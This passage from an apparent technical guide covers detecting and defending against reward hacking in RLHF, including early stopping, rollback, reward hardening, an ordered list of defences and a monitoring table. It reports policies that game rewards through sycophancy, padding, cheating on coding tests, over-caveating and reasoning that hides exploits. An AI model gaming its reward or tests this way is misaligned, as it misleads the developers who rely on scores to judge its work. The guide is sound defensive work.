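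The testbed's design is also useful in training. A team can reward the policy with one set of tests, keep a stricter set hidden and log how often responses pass the first set but fail the second. Closing a loophole once the team finds it doesn't restrict good answers the way a strong KL penalty can. But checkable rewards still need regular maintenance, as Anthropic's month-long freeze shows.

Many tasks are only partly checkable. In a coding assistant, for example, tests can score whether the code works while a reward model scores the explanation. The team then needs to harden only the reward model, but it still has to check that a pleasant explanation can't make up for broken code in the combined score.

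### Stopping early and rolling back

Early stopping depends on detecting when true performance peaks, and Beigi and colleagues found that the warning signs differ between tasks. On coding, true performance collapsed abruptly once the policy began exploiting the reward. On summaries, it peaked early and then declined. On sycophancy, it rose with the reward for a long time before the two diverged. A stopping point chosen on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

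The reward score does little to distinguish exploits from genuine responses. In another test by Beigi and colleagues, the reward model gave high-scoring genuine responses an average of 0.91 and high-scoring exploits 0.89. GPT-4, given only the text, scored them 0.78 and 0.34. An outside judge can therefore detect many exploits that the reward model misses, though invented rules misled the judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

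Once a team finds an exploit, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is safer than trying to train the exploit away, because policies recovered poorly in iterated RLHF. Rolling back requires frequent checkpoints. In Jose and Stastny's runs with synthetic documents, nearly every policy was cheating after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps, so a team that saved only the final model would have had no earlier checkpoint to restore.

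Early stopping gives up any quality the policy could have gained from training longer against a hardened reward model. It is the better choice when the policy's peak quality with the unhardened reward model is already good enough for the product.

### When hardening is not worth it

The case for skipping protection is clearest when optimization is light, because training may end before a hardened reward model overtakes a plain one. In iterated RLHF, different ways of combining reward models gave similar quality up to about 50 nats, so the extra compute for scoring with an ensemble brought little benefit in that range.

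A strong reward model, like the larger one in *Nemotron-Cascade*, weakens the case too, because it lowers $p$ while $c$ stays the same.

Hardening can be especially harmful when the most valuable answers are unusual. Suppose 1% of a model's research ideas are worth 100 and the rest are worth 1. A defence that replaces half of the best ideas with ordinary ones lowers the average value by about 25%. A test of 100 ideas would contain only about one of the best, so it could easily miss this loss. If an expert reads every idea before anyone acts on it, exploits also do less damage, which makes $L$ smaller and weakens the case for hardening.

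Some defences only replace one exploit with another. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews evidence that reward hacking can persist even when the form of the exploit changes. For example, Anthropic's reward for honesty led its model to add too many caveats. Beigi and colleagues likewise describe retraining the reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. The reduction from $p$ to $p'$ should therefore count every exploit the team can find, not just the one the defence targets, because a length penalty that halves padding but doubles flattery may have no net benefit.

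### An order for trying defences

This order starts with changes that take little compute and are easy to undo.

1. Run a plain baseline with at least three seeds and save checkpoints often. Use an outside judge to find the peak, and write down estimates of $c$, $p$ and $L$. If $pL$ is smaller than the cost of the simplest defence, keep the plain model and continue monitoring.

2. Repair the reward. Use a program wherever the task allows it, try to cheat it, and close the loopholes. Test new reward signals together as well as separately, since each of OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had looked beneficial on its own. If a known loophole has to stay in a coding task for now, try inoculation prompting and check whether it reduces misconduct elsewhere.

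3. Tune the KL coefficient and the stopping point together, because a loose penalty with a well-chosen stopping point may beat a tight penalty. Check the policy's answers as well as its written reasoning, which may not mention an exploit.

4. If exploits remain, have people label responses from the latest policy. Pool these labels with the old ones, retrain the reward model and restart the policy from the original fine-tuned model. Expect smaller gains after about three rounds.

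5. For long training runs, compare a larger reward model with an ensemble or a weight-averaged model at the same total compute.

6. Use uncertainty penalties, adversarial training or a detector for the exploits that are left. Have people check a sample of the responses that the method penalizes or labels as rejected, and include good but unusual answers in the test.

7. Repeat the break-even calculation with the measured values. Remove each defence in turn, and leave it out if quality and the total rate of exploitation don't get worse.

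Throughout training, people should read some of the highest-scoring responses, because exploits tend to be concentrated there. In the high-scoring responses that Beigi and colleagues examined, exploits outnumbered genuine answers by 74 to 32 for sycophancy, 109 to 10 for length and 303 to 2 for coding. The table lists what else to log and how to respond to it.

| What to log | Signs that call for more protection | Signs that call for less |
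|---|---|---|
| Reward and an outside judge's score | Reward rises while the judge's score stalls or falls | Both level off below the plain model's peak |
| Highest-scoring responses, read by people | Many use the same trick | Good answers rank first without the defence but not with it |
| Responses that pass the training tests but fail hidden ones | Their share rises | Their share is near zero, but the policy solves fewer problems than the baseline |
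| Length, lists and unusual words in high- and low-scoring responses to the same prompt | One feature predicts the reward regardless of quality | A useful feature disappears, such as lists in recipes |
| Warnings and reviewers' decisions | Reviewers dismiss warnings that later prove correct | Most warnings concern good responses |

If the signs suggest that more protection is needed, the team should first roll back to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared. If they suggest that less is needed, the team should loosen one setting at a time and rerun the same tests after each change, including those for exploits it has already fixed.
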